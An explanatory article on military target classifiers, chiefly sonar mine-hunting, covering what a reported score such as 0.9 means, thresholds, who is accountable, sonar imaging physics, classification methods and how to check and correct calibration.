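# Human understanding of and accountability for the probabilities reported by military target classifiers

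## What a target classifier reports and who acts on it

A target classifier is software that sorts the objects in sensor data into classes, such as mine or rock, tank or truck, and attaches a number to each result. Engineers call the field automatic target recognition, or ATR. Armed forces use it on sonar, radar, infrared and video, largely because their sensors collect more images than their analysts can review. People decide whether to act on the number, and if things go wrong, other people ask whether it justified the decision.

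Suppose an underwater vehicle surveys a shipping channel for mines with side-scan sonar, which builds a picture of the seabed from echoes. An object half buried in the sand appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, and the classifier labels it a mine with a score of 0.9. The operator can dismiss it, send the vehicle back to look from another angle, or send a diver or a robotic craft down to it. Wrongly dismissing it would leave a live mine under the shipping lane, but a needless dive takes time, and a channel may hold hundreds of such objects.

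That contact is invented, but the US Navy did search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of the operation. Robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could swim to it and attach an explosive charge.

### What the label claims

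Mine-hunters separate detection, classification and identification. In the typical definitions given by the Federation of American Scientists' *Long Term Mine Reconnaissance System [LMRS]*, detection establishes that an object is present, classification decides whether it is mine-like, and identification determines whether a mine-like object is a mine. John Femiani, a computer scientist who works on mine detection, describes the same order in Down To Earth's *How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them*. A wide sonar search produces many contacts (anything unusual in the data), software sorts them into mine-like and benign, and divers or cameras confirm.

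Under these definitions, the classifier has reported only that the half-buried object resembles a mine. It could correctly label an oil drum of the right size and shape "mine-like". The 0.9 could be the probability that the object is mine-like or that it is a mine, depending on how people labelled the training images. The operator may not be able to tell which from the word on the screen.

Outside mine warfare the terms change again. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats detection, classification, recognition and identification as increasingly specific decisions, and says each programme should define them. In one programme concerned with people on foot, "identified" meant that a person was carrying a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, it could mean naming a person from their face. A reader who finds the word in an incident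 report therefore needs to know which meaning applied.

Strictly, automatic target recognition runs unaided, while aided target recognition keeps a person in the decision and uses software to lighten that person's work. According to the chapter, most systems sold as automatic are actually aided. SeeByte's *ATR System*, a company page for a sonar classifier supplied to the US, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies, calls the product an "assist tool". But a version that runs aboard the vehicle can feed contacts to SeeByte's autonomy software, which then sends vehicles back to inspect them. A system can therefore direct reinspection automatically while only assisting with the decision to destroy a target.

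### Errors, scores and thresholds

Clutter means harmless things that resemble targets. On the seabed, these are rocks, debris and small bottom features. According to the National Academies' *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), a few real mines can make an effective minefield where the bottom is rough and full of mine-like objects, and an enemy can lay dummy mines for the same purpose. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none, and a missed target is a real one that the classifier fails to report.

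Both terms depend on knowing which objects are really mines. Searchers tend to discover false alarms, because a diver goes down and finds a rock. A missed mine goes uncounted unless a tester put it there. In Hormuz, the International Maritime Organization estimated that there were about 80 mines in the main lanes, and an Iranian official claimed that only Tehran knew where all of them lay. The Financial Times account that Stephen N R relays contained one confirmed sighting. Nobody outside Iran could have worked out from these reports what share of the mines the searchers had found.

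The 0.9 itself is a score, a raw number between 0 and 1. It earns the name of probability only under conditions, several of which *Definitions and Performance Measures* sets out for a tank with a score of 0.8:

- The values for all the possible classes must add up to 1.
- The training images and the new images must be random samples from the same population.
- Designers often assume that every class is equally common before the sensor has looked at anything, so that tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier each start at one third.

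With only two classes, mine and harmless, that last assumption would mean that half of all contacts are mines, which is true of few seabeds. The score can be trusted if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the contacts scored 0.9 turn out to be mines.

People also call the score "confidence", which adds to the confusion. The chapter uses the term more strictly, with a confidence interval describing uncertainty about the score itself. For example, there might be an 80 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.7 and 0.9. When an operator hears "90 percent confidence", the number is usually just the raw score.

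A threshold determines which scores lead to action. Lowering it lets the system find more targets but also raises more false alarms. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a report of the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, gives figures for this trade-off in the radar algorithms of the time. When set to find nine targets in ten, they raised about one false alarm from clutter per square kilometre. When set to find half, they raised about one per fifty square kilometres. Those algorithms are old, but current ones still have this trade-off.

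Two thresholds often apply, and it is easy to notice only one. The operator's rule might be to take a second look at anything above 0.8. But the software has already filtered the contacts using a threshold of its own, and the operator cannot reconsider an object that never appeared on the list. According to Dougherty, this earlier threshold is chosen by the developer and, "in well designed systems, the user".

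### Who knows what about the number

The people who supply the data come first in the chain. SeeByte trains its algorithms on data from its customers, and says a well-tuned result needs two to three thousand views of a target. Whoever collected those views knows which seabeds and which mines they cover, and how sure the people labelling them were. The labellers' certainty matters because the "truth" in field data is expert opinion, errors included, according to the textbook chapter. Real mines are scarce as training material, and Australian defence scientists have been studying synthetic images as a substitute, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Minehunting robots get smart* (2020).

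Developers know the assumptions inside the software and the conditions they tuned it for. SeeByte says its classifier works only on the sonar it was tuned for, at the same range, altitude and other settings, and that only its Edinburgh office can retrain it. If the software classifies every lobster pot as a mine, the crew cannot correct it at sea, though a navy can plug in another supplier's algorithm.

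The US Navy is trying to correct its mine-detection models faster. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) describes a contract worth up to $99.7 million for Project AMMO, under which Domino's platform monitors the models in the field, identifies failures and sends out corrections. Domino says it has cut the time an update takes from as long as six months to days; the Navy had no immediate comment. If the claim holds, two scores of 0.9 reported a week apart may come from different models, and an inquiry would need to know which model produced each score.

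Testers know how the classifier performed on a particular set of data, not how it will perform in use. Sometimes they cannot establish even the first. By the chapter's calculation, verifying a rate of one false alarm per thousand square kilometres would require somebody to establish the truth about every object in an area nearly the size of Connecticut. Testers also depend on others for data. Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, could not determine whether a class of US warships was effective at mine-hunting, because the Navy had not supplied enough data on two of the airborne systems involved. That gap concerned the ships' whole mine-hunting package, of which classification software is one part. DOT&E records that the Navy had already authorised full-rate production of the package's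 uncrewed boat and sonar in fiscal 2023, and that in June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified the ships, together with other remaining forces, as meeting requirements in the Middle East.

Operators have knowledge of the place that everyone upstream lacks. Phil Chapple, who wrote mine-detection software for the Australian agency, says that a trained operator could generally do better than the software because people know what is likely to lie where. He adds that operators, unlike the software, tire and begin to miss things. Operators rarely see the training data, or even the same picture as the classifier. The chapter describes a classifier that receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the person watches 8-bit video at 30. Checking the score against the screen is therefore imperfect, because the evidence behind the score may not appear there.

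The commander decides how much risk to accept in a channel and when ships may use it, often from a tally of contacts that doesn't show individual scores such as 0.9. The legal adviser has to judge whether a planned use of force meets the rules, and needs the test conditions and the threshold more than any single score. Neither can work out from the score what the developer assumed or what the tester never measured, so someone has to tell them.

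### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can have three roles in a machine's actions. They may have to approve each action, which specialists call being "in the loop". They may watch the machine and be able to stop it, which is called being "on the loop". Or they may set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time and a list of target types, and then let the machine run. States base official definitions of autonomous weapons on distinctions of this kind.

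Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on orders as well as technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts that person in the loop. Under different orders, the same drone would be able to attack without anyone's approval.

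People need different things from the classifier depending on their role. Someone who approves every action can consider each contact and its score, such as 0.9, individually. A supervisor has to pick out the doubtful cases from a stream and can stop only the actions they notice in time. People who set limits in advance never see the score. They choose a threshold, so they need to know how often objects that score above it will turn out to be harmless in the area where they are sending the machine.

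A single mine-hunting mission can mix these positions. Communicating through water is difficult, so a vehicle may break off its search pattern and circle a suspicious object under limits that people set before launch. It may then surface, signal the operator and wait for instructions. A claim that "a human was in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which action the human controlled.

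### Whether the number was right, understood and answered for

Suppose the operator sends a diver to the half-buried object and the diver finds an oil drum. People may lump together three complaints that need different evidence: that the classifier was wrong, that the operator misread its output, and that nobody will take the blame.

Finding one oil drum doesn't show that a score of 0.9 was wrong, because even if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, about one in ten contacts with that score will be harmless. Showing that the score was wrong takes a record of many contacts with similar scores. Operators' actions show whether they understand the score. Some may treat 0.9 as certainty, and others may ignore it after a week of finding oil drums. Even if the score were perfect, someone would have to answer for the dive, and who that is depends on duties and records. It might be the operator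 who ordered the dive, the commander who sent divers to everything above 0.8, or the officials who accepted the classifier for service.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical submarine officer whose screen labels each vessel with a class and a confidence, and displays a warning when the classifier needs human input. A graphic then shows the confidence in each of the two candidate labels. This should help the officer understand the output, but the display would be just as clear if all the figures were wrong.

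### Surveys, weapons and target lists

A survey classifier, like the one in the mine-hunting example, is mostly used to decide where to look next. A diver or a camera then checks what it flags, so a false alarm mainly wastes time. This makes an uncertain score less risky to use, at least as far as false alarms go.

A weapon may act on its classifier's output without anyone checking it. How much this matters depends on whether a person has already selected the target. Dougherty judged in 2005 that such software was not ready to release weapons or choose targets by itself, but that guiding a weapon onto a target a person had selected was well within reach. Once a person has selected the target, the search area is small, false alarms are unlikely, and designers can set the threshold low. Otherwise, the main worry is that the classifier will label harmless objects as targets. At high detection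 settings, the radar algorithms in the report labelled half of the non-targets as targets, and 90 percent when the non-targets were vehicles of similar size. Newer methods may do much better, but a high detection rate alone would not show it. Weapons that choose their own targets are no longer hypothetical. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator.

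Target-nomination software combines many sources, such as imagery, intercepted messages and records, and proposes people or places for attack. It may assign a category that no picture can confirm, such as membership of an armed group, and there may be no equivalent of the diver. Just Security notes that in the Iran war AI already automates or advises on steps before anyone aims a weapon, and that it is unclear where some planned systems of this kind would fall under Pentagon policy.

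Evidence from one of these uses may not apply to another. SeeByte's classifier needs new tuning even to move from one sonar to the next. A mine-hunting operator who responds sensibly to a reported probability of 0.9 may have time to send the vehicle round again, while Dougherty lists limited time, small displays and high stress among the conditions in an attack aircraft. A good result with mine-hunting operators is a reason to run the same test with pilots, who may have to decide after one look.

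## How sonar and other sensors turn a partly hidden object into a score

A sonar sends out a pulse of sound and turns the echoes into an image. One program picks out the patches worth examining, and another calculates how closely each patch fits its model of a mine. The operator sees the result as a score, such as 0.9. Later steps can rarely restore information that an earlier step lost. For example, if no sound reached the far side of an object, the software cannot recover the shape of that side.

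### From pulse to picture

A side-scan sonar sends short pulses of sound to either side of the vehicle carrying it and records how strongly the echoes return. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that arrives after a tenth of a second has come from 75 metres away. Each pulse gives one line of an image, running outwards from the vehicle. As the vehicle moves forward, the lines build up into a map of the seabed.

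The bright patch in the mine-hunting example is the strong echo from the object's near face. The dark area behind it, called the acoustic shadow, is a strip the sound could not reach. People interpret sonar images by the shape and strength of both marks, and many classifiers also use both, according to Cook and Brown's *Analysis of Shadow Contrast for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*.

On a flat bottom, the length of an object's shadow is its distance from the sonar times its height, divided by the difference between the sonar's height above the bottom and the object's. With the sonar 10 metres up, an object half a metre high casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long at a distance of 40 metres and 4.2 metres long at 80 metres. If sand covers the object's lower half, its shadow at 40 metres shrinks to about 1 metre. A fully exposed object half as high would cast the same shadow, so shadow length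 alone can't distinguish a large half-buried object from a small exposed one.

The picture from an ordinary side-scan sonar gets coarser with distance because the beam widens. At 100 kilohertz the wavelength in seawater is 1.5 centimetres, and the beam from an array one metre long is about 1.5 metres wide at a range of 100 metres, three times the width of our half-metre object. *Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, a textbook extract by O'Reilly, explains that a longer array or a higher frequency gives a sharper picture. But a vehicle can only carry an array of limited length, and water absorbs higher frequencies faster, so a sonar that uses them covers a narrower strip.

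Synthetic aperture sonar solves this problem by using the vehicle's movement. The vehicle pings the same patch of seabed many times as it passes, and a computer combines the echoes as if one much longer array had recorded them. A distant patch stays in the beam for longer, so more pings contribute to its image, which makes up for the beam widening with distance. The resolution is therefore the same at every range. *Advances in Self-Supervised Learning for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data Processing* (Sheffield, Bobe and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the advantage over side-scan sonar. Synthetic aperture sonar can show details a few centimetres across at ranges of a hundred metres or more.

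### What the sea and the seabed take away

To combine the echoes correctly, the computer has to know where the sonar was at each ping to within a small fraction of a wavelength, which at 100 kilohertz means a millimetre or so. Hansen's *Robust synthetic aperture sonar for autonomous underwater vehicles* describes several sources of error. Rough ground forces the vehicle off a straight track, and currents make it travel at an angle to its heading. A wrong estimate of the speed of sound puts the image out of focus. In shallow water, sound also reaches the sonar by indirect paths, such as by bouncing off the surface, and these late echoes degrade the image. The classifier then receives an image in which the object's outline is blurred and stray sound has turned its shadow from black to grey.

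A partly buried object returns a smaller, weaker echo and casts a shorter shadow, and what remains visible may look like a stone. Ripples in the sand add bright and dark bands, which can break up a real shadow or resemble one. Sledge, Byrne and colleagues (2024) write in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation of Circular-Scan, Synthetic-Aperture-Sonar Imagery* that kelp, rocky outcrops and coral can hide a target partly or completely, whereas an object on flat sand is often easy to find. They suggest using knowledge of the seabed to decide when to trust a classifier.

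Even on flat sand, an object's sonar image depends on the viewing angle. A cylinder seen from the side returns a long bright line, but from the end it may return only a small spot. Hansen, Groen and Callow add in *Image Enhancement in Synthetic Aperture Sonar* that some objects let sound through, resonate, or bounce the sound around several times before it returns, which complicates recognition. So two images of the same object can differ more than images of two different objects do.

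### Lower frequencies for buried objects

The sonar frequencies that give the sharpest pictures barely penetrate sand. *Simulation and Testing Results for a Sub-Bottom Imaging Sonar* (Brown, Johnson and Brownstead, 2018) reports that at a lower frequency, 20 kilohertz, medium sand absorbs 10 decibels per metre and very fine silt absorbs 1.4. A pulse that travels down one metre and back therefore loses 20 decibels in the sand, leaving a hundredth of its energy, but only 2.8 decibels in the silt, leaving about half.

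The loss rises roughly in proportion to frequency. At 100 kilohertz, sound making the same trip through sand would lose around 100 decibels, and nothing useful would return. Hansen (2013) notes in *Introduction to sonar* that seismic surveyors, who need sound to travel through sediment, typically use lower frequencies. But the wavelength at 20 kilohertz is 7.5 centimetres, five times as long as at 100 kilohertz, so an array of the same size produces a much coarser picture.

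Brown and colleagues showed what such a sonar can find, though they did not compare frequencies. They first simulated an aluminium cylinder 61 centimetres long under a metre of sediment. It stood out clearly in silt. In sand it was still 10 to 11 decibels stronger than the background, although false echoes from sound bouncing between the seabed and the surface nearly covered it. The simulation assumed that the operators knew the exact speed of sound in the sediment, which they would not in practice.

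The field trial was shallower. In March 2017, the team placed shot puts and solid aluminium cylinders on the bed of a Pennsylvania reservoir, exposed by low winter water, and buried some of them up to 20 centimetres deep. Once the reservoir had refilled, they surveyed the site from a pontoon boat and imaged fully buried objects. They knew exactly where every object lay, which is rare in this field.

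In places the boundary between silt and clay reflected more sound than the cylinders did, so the team had to estimate this background and remove it before anyone could read the images. The direct echo from the shot puts was lost in the boundary's reflection, and the image probably showed the sound the metal gave off as it vibrated instead. That sound could eventually help distinguish manufactured objects from natural ones.

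The lower frequency reached buried clutter as well as the buried objects. Two other bright spots looked almost as strong as a pair of cylinders nearby. When the water was low again a year later, the researchers dug at those spots and found two flat rocks, each with a flat face upwards.

### What more angles add

A single sonar pass shows an object from one side. A vehicle that circles the object can record echoes from every direction, and the shadow moves as it circles, revealing different faces. Sledge and colleagues use these circular scans and say they show shape much better than images from straight tracks. However, only a small central area is covered from every direction. Outside it, the sonar records each spot from only some directions, and shadows make the classification less certain.

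Several sonar views of an object help only if the software aligns them. Bryan, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys*, trained a neural network to predict, from two simulated sonar images of a munition, how it would look from a third position. The network reproduced the movement of the echo and shadow well, but lost details such as tail fins. Misaligning the views slightly made the predicted images much worse. Navigation error can therefore spoil the combination of two images even if each is sharp.

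Combining several views also appears to reduce false alarms. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, funded a project on unexploded ordnance that combined predictions from different views, frequency bands and networks. The project summary reports, without giving figures, that this greatly reduced false alarms while keeping detection as high as clearance work requires. How far a second look should change a probability depends on whether both looks share the same errors.

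A side-looking sonar leaves a gap in coverage directly beneath the vehicle. The manufacturer Kraken's paper *SAS Nadir Gap Coverage with Centimetric Resolution* (2020) describes filling it with a short-range sonar and either a laser or a second type of echo sounder, and reports that full coverage raised the area surveyed per hour by 33 percent. Without these extra sensors, the vehicle has to cover the gap on a neighbouring track. If it doesn't, the absence of contacts there is not evidence that the strip is clear. The same is true of ground that lay in the shadow of a rock.

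### From picture to contact to features

A survey produces too many images for a slow classifier to examine in full, so a fast program, often called a prescreener, first cuts out small patches that return unusually strong echoes. Only these patches become contacts. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) started with 500,000 such patches from three sea regions. Clutter still far outnumbered targets, with 159 harmless patches for every target in the set used to monitor training.

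The prescreener therefore applies one of the thresholds that operators never see. If the echo from a mostly buried mine is too weak to pass that threshold, the mine gets no score rather than a low one.

Next, the software standardizes the patches. Moore's team resized each one to 256 pixels square and adjusted its brightness so that the darkest pixel became 0 and the brightest 255. This makes the patches easier to compare, but a faint object and a strongly reflecting one may end up equally bright, and the network can no longer use the difference in overall strength.

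The classifier then works from features, which are measurements that may help to separate one class from another. Engineers used to choose features by hand, such as the outline of the echo, the shape of the shadow or statistics describing the surrounding seabed. Neural networks learn their own from labelled images. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) recounts an early comparison in which a ten-layer network did better on synthetic aperture images than the older type of classifier tested against it. Learned features can be harder to examine in an inquiry because they may have no name, whereas an operator understands what "shadow length" means.

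### Matching a template or a physical model

Template matching is the oldest of the three approaches covered here and the easiest to explain to an operator. Engineers simulate the sonar images, including shadows, that known mines would produce from various positions, and the software compares each contact with these templates. It may calculate a correlation, which is close to 1 when the bright and dark areas coincide and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software then labels the contact with the class of the best-matching template and uses that template's correlation as the score.

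A correlation of 0.9 describes how similar two pictures are. It does not mean a 90 percent chance that the object is a mine, because a rock of the right shape could match just as well. McKay, Monga and Raj (2017) write in *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification* that the method's use is also limited because it needs software that accurately reproduces the physics of sonar. If the templates show only exposed mines, a half-buried one will match poorly.

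An advantage of physical models is that the physics stays the same when the seabed changes. *Single View Seafloor Recovery from Imaging Sonar via Differentiable Rendering* (2026) tests this on a related problem, estimating seabed height from one image. The program adjusts a model of the seabed until the simulated sonar image matches the real one, and it needs no training. A neural network made smaller errors on synthetic scenes like those in its training data. Its advantage shrank considerably on different scenes, and the physical method did better on every measure on a standard simulated benchmark. The study did not classify objects, so it supports physical matching for mines only indirectly.

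### Explaining an image with a few stored examples

Sparse representation replaces simulated templates with stored images. Suppose the library holds pictures of blocks, cones, spheres and cylinders. The software tries to rebuild the new image as a weighted sum of library images, while paying a penalty for each one it uses. The penalty forces most of the weights to zero, which is what "sparse" means. In symbols, *y* is the new image, *X* the library and *β* the list of weights, and the software looks for the *β* that makes this total smallest:

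(squared difference between *y* and *Xβ*) + *λ* × (number of non-zero weights in *β*)

The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For each class, the software then keeps only that class's weights and measures how much of the image they leave unexplained. It picks the class that leaves the least unexplained.

This works badly if the new object is off-centre or turned differently from the stored ones. McKay and colleagues' method, pose-corrected sparsity, therefore compares small patches taken from the bright parts of each image. Patches still match when the object has shifted, and to some extent when it has rotated. Despite the method's name, the software never works out how the object is lying or turns it round. The method also sets a separate penalty for each class, so that a class with examples varied enough to fit almost anything isn't chosen too easily.

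For each patch, the software measures how much each class leaves unexplained, which is called the reconstruction error. It divides 1 by each class's error, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the error is 0.2 for blocks and 0.4 for each of the other three classes, the inverses are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and blocks score 0.4 for that patch. The software then multiplies each class's scores across all the patches and picks the class with the largest product. Each score is a comparison of reconstruction errors, although the scaling makes it look like a probability.

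The best reconstruction doesn't always give the right class. McKay's team compared their method with a common alternative on eight images, using the same library and patches. The alternative reconstructed the images much more faithfully, but it labelled every object a block or a sphere and got four right. The team's method got seven right despite its poorer reconstructions.

The main tests used 60 images for each of the four shapes, made by using US Navy software to add simulated objects to backgrounds from real sonar surveys. With only ten training images per shape, the method recognised more than 80 percent of the test objects when the image included a lot of surrounding seabed, and it did better than three other methods. However, each round of testing used just 36 images, and a simulated object may blend into the seabed less convincingly than a real object that has lain there for years.

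All four classes were mine-like shapes, so the classifier would have to label a rock as one of them. The team therefore added a check for unfamiliar objects, which compares the spread of the patch scores with the usual spread for the chosen class. They tested it on ten images of tyre-shaped objects, which the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier labelled all ten as spheres, and the check flagged all ten as unfamiliar. It flagged none of the 12 images of familiar shapes. The check is a useful safeguard, but the trial was small and included no rocks.

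### Neural networks and the softmax formula

A neural network passes the image through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers in those layers, called weights, come from training, in which a program runs labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The last layer produces one raw number, *z*, for each class. A formula called softmax usually turns these into scores:

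score for class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of classes and exp(*z*) is 2.718 raised to the power *z*. Suppose the network gives our half-buried object 3.2 for mine and 1.0 for rock. The exponentials are about 24.5 and 2.7, so the score for mine is 24.5 divided by 27.2, or 0.90.

For a given list of classes, the score depends only on the gaps between the raw numbers. Values of −5.0 for mine and −7.2 for rock would also give 0.90, even if such low numbers were a sign that the contact looked like neither. If the developer added a class for lobster pots and the same sonar image got a raw number of 2.5 for it, the score for mine would drop to 0.62.

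Softmax makes the scores add up to 1, but it does not calibrate them. Bryan and colleagues put the word "probability" in quotation marks when describing their network's output. Bayesian neural networks, which produce a range of scores for one image, are meant to do better, but checking whether they do requires calibration tests.

Training choices can push the scores further from true frequencies. Because most of their images were easy clutter, Moore and colleagues used focal loss, a training rule that concentrates on hard cases by giving less weight to images the network already classifies correctly. At their setting, an image whose correct class already scores 0.9 gets a hundredth of its usual weight. The researchers warn that classifiers trained this way are poorly calibrated. They searched for the threshold that gave the best result instead of assuming it was 0.5.

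### A new seabed and few labelled examples

Moore, Hurt and Malof trained their networks on two sea regions and tested them on the third, then repeated this for each region. This resembles a navy taking a classifier somewhere new. They compared 14 networks, most of them much larger than is usual in sonar work, with two small ones from earlier research. Their main measure was average precision, the share of alarms that are real targets, averaged over all levels of detection. The best large network scored 89.5 out of 100, and the two small ones scored 55 and 57.

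This gain came when the researchers started large networks from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, and used techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training images. Large networks that started from random weights scored 58 at most, about the same as the small ones. For one network, training on the photographs alone raised the score from 20 to 79. The ordnance project summarised by SERDP-ESTCP used networks far smaller than usual and reported that they performed well even on objects absent from the training data. The two results are compatible if small networks can do without the ImageNet training and the techniques against memorising that large ones need.

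The best network's result of 89.5 is probably inflated. The researchers chose its settings using results from the same three regions they tested it on. They also adjusted the mix of images so that nearly one in five showed a target. With more clutter, the same network would raise more false alarms for each mine it found, and its average precision would fall.

When data are scarce, developers also alter the images they have to create more training examples. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Moore, Vetaw and Malof, 2026) tested this on data with only 1,660 targets among about 37,000 patches. Randomly enlarging or shrinking the images raised one network's average precision from 75 to 85, and a combination of four alterations raised it to 86. The same combination left a second network at 28, slightly worse than with no alterations, which shows that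 a combination tuned for one network can fail on another. Some of the helpful alterations produced images that no real sonar could have recorded. Because the researchers split the images at random and not by location, the results give little evidence of how either network would perform on a new seabed.

Another approach starts with unlabelled images, which are plentiful. Sheffield and colleagues trained a network on 400,000 of them by having it match two altered versions of the same image. They then trained a simple classifier on the features the network had learned, using at most 6,000 labelled images and sometimes only 1 percent of those. This method beat a network trained on the labelled images alone, but they report the improvement only relative to a baseline, so readers can't tell how many objects the system would miss. One version ranked higher with 1 percent of the labels than with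 10 percent, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences between versions.

*BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a harder change of conditions. Its developers pre-trained a model on side-scan images from the Catalan coast that contained no man-made structures, then tested it on shipwrecks in Lake Huron surveyed with a different sonar. They report that it outlined the wrecks better than six earlier models, including ones trained on labelled images from the lake. This is encouraging evidence that learned features can carry over to a different body of water and a different sensor. But a wreck is much larger than a mine, and the test covered only 13 wreck sites.

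Simulation can supply as many labelled images as needed, and what each one shows is known for certain. Bryan and colleagues used 18,000 unlabelled simulated images and up to 700 labelled ones to train a classifier for bombs and shells. The classifier was more accurate when it first learned to predict new views than when they used the other training methods they tried, but accuracy levelled off at around 80 percent. The noise and speckle added to imitate real sonar reduced accuracy most, and the smallest objects were hard even for people to see. The simulated seabed was only a rough approximation, so the 80 percent figure is a benchmark for later tests on real data and doesn't predict their results.

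### Radar images and passive sonar

Imaging radar works much like synthetic aperture sonar, but with radio waves instead of sound. An aircraft or satellite combines echoes from many positions along its path, and strong reflectors appear bright. Radio waves fade quickly in water, so the method suits targets on land or on the surface. Labelled examples are scarce here too. In *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification*, Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one set of radar images, then classified images from another, the standard MSTAR set, by finding the most similar labelled examples. With ten labelled images per class, 95.9 percent of the answers were correct. The labelled images came from MSTAR, so the system still had examples of the conditions in that set.

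Passive sonar only listens, so it can't find a silent mine, and its classifiers sort vessels by the noise they make. The evidence is a pattern of frequencies over time rather than an echo and a shadow. One common analysis picks out the propeller's rhythm in the noise, which can be used to work out how many shafts and blades a ship has and how fast they turn. Engineers can also turn the sound into an image of its frequencies and give that to the same kinds of neural network, with softmax or a similar formula at the end.

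Reported accuracies vary widely. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Techniques for Passive Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Song and Mohsin, 2025) lists one system that reached 99.3 percent on ShipsEar, a public collection of ship recordings, and another that reached 77 percent on ShipsEar, 75 percent on a second collection and 95 percent on a third. Researchers often cut long recordings into pieces a few seconds long to get more training data. If pieces of one recording end up in both the training and the test set, the classifier may do well by recognising that particular ship on that particular day. A ship that wasn't in the training data would be a much harder test.

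## Checking whether the score can be believed

The ship recordings show how a careless test can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The score needs a separate check, because a classifier can pick the right class most of the time and still report the wrong probabilities. Neither softmax nor template matching guarantees calibration, so somebody has to collect many contacts, establish what each one was, and count how many at each score were mines.

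### Counting mines at each score

Suppose a navy runs its classifier over a test range and then establishes what all 1,000 contacts were:

| Score | Contacts | Mines | Share that were mines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 20% | none |

The classifier is calibrated at 0.2 but overconfident at 0.9. A commander who sent divers to all 200 high-scoring contacts would expect 20 wasted dives and get 50.

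Developers usually boil such a table down to an average calibration error, which the technical literature calls expected calibration error. They sort the contacts into bands by score, find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of targets, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more contacts:

average calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of contacts in the band) × |average score − share that are targets|

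The high band holds a fifth of the contacts, so the average gap is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.03, or 3 points. All of that error comes from the contacts on which people are most likely to act, where the gap is 15 points. A supplier who quotes the average should therefore also give the gap in each band.

The result also depends on where developers draw the bands. A wide band might contain equal numbers of contacts scored 0.7, all of them mines, and contacts scored 0.9, of which 60 percent are mines. The average score and the share of mines would both be 0.8, so the errors would cancel and the band would look perfectly calibrated. Narrow bands avoid this but soon have too few contacts. If a band held only 20 contacts scored 0.9 and 15 were mines, the gap would again be 15 points, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap at least that large about one time in 23. With 150 mines among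 200 contacts, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. In the example, 310 of the 1,000 contacts were mines, so software that gave every contact a score of 0.31 would have no calibration error but wouldn't help anyone decide where to dive. Log loss measures both calibration and the ability to separate mines from rocks. For each contact, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the score the classifier gave to the true class. The penalty is 0.11 if the classifier gave the true class 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave the wrong class 0.9 and therefore the true class only 0.1.

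### Correcting the scores after training

The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network unchanged. Developers divide its raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the constant that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of contacts with known identities. The half-buried object had raw numbers of 3.2 for mine and 1.0 for rock, which softmax turned into a score of 0.90. A temperature of 2 halves the raw numbers to 1.6 and 0.5 and lowers the score to 0.75, which matches the share of mines that the navy found among its high-scoring contacts.

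Temperature scaling applies the same constant to every contact, so a temperature of 2 would also raise the 800 correct scores of 0.2 to 0.33. A temperature of about 1.2 gives the lowest log loss. It changes the scores of 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.86 and 0.24, which raises the average calibration error from 0.03 to nearly 0.06. Temperature scaling suits a network that is overconfident at both ends, but this one is overconfident only at high scores. More flexible corrections can treat high and low scores separately, but they need more contacts of known identity.

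Temperature scaling also can't change which class scores highest. With two classes, the top score never drops below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't fix a network that gives unfamiliar objects 0.9 and is right about a quarter of the time. A correction fitted in one channel may fail in the next, for instance because mines are rarer there, which requires a separate adjustment.

### Asking several networks, or one network several times

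An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. The software averages their scores. Five networks might give the half-buried object 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.75, and the operator can see from the spread that the answer depends on which network is used. Running five networks takes five times as much computing as running one. An ensemble also doesn't protect against a gap that all five networks share. If nobody included sand-covered mines in the training images, all five may give the same wrong answer.

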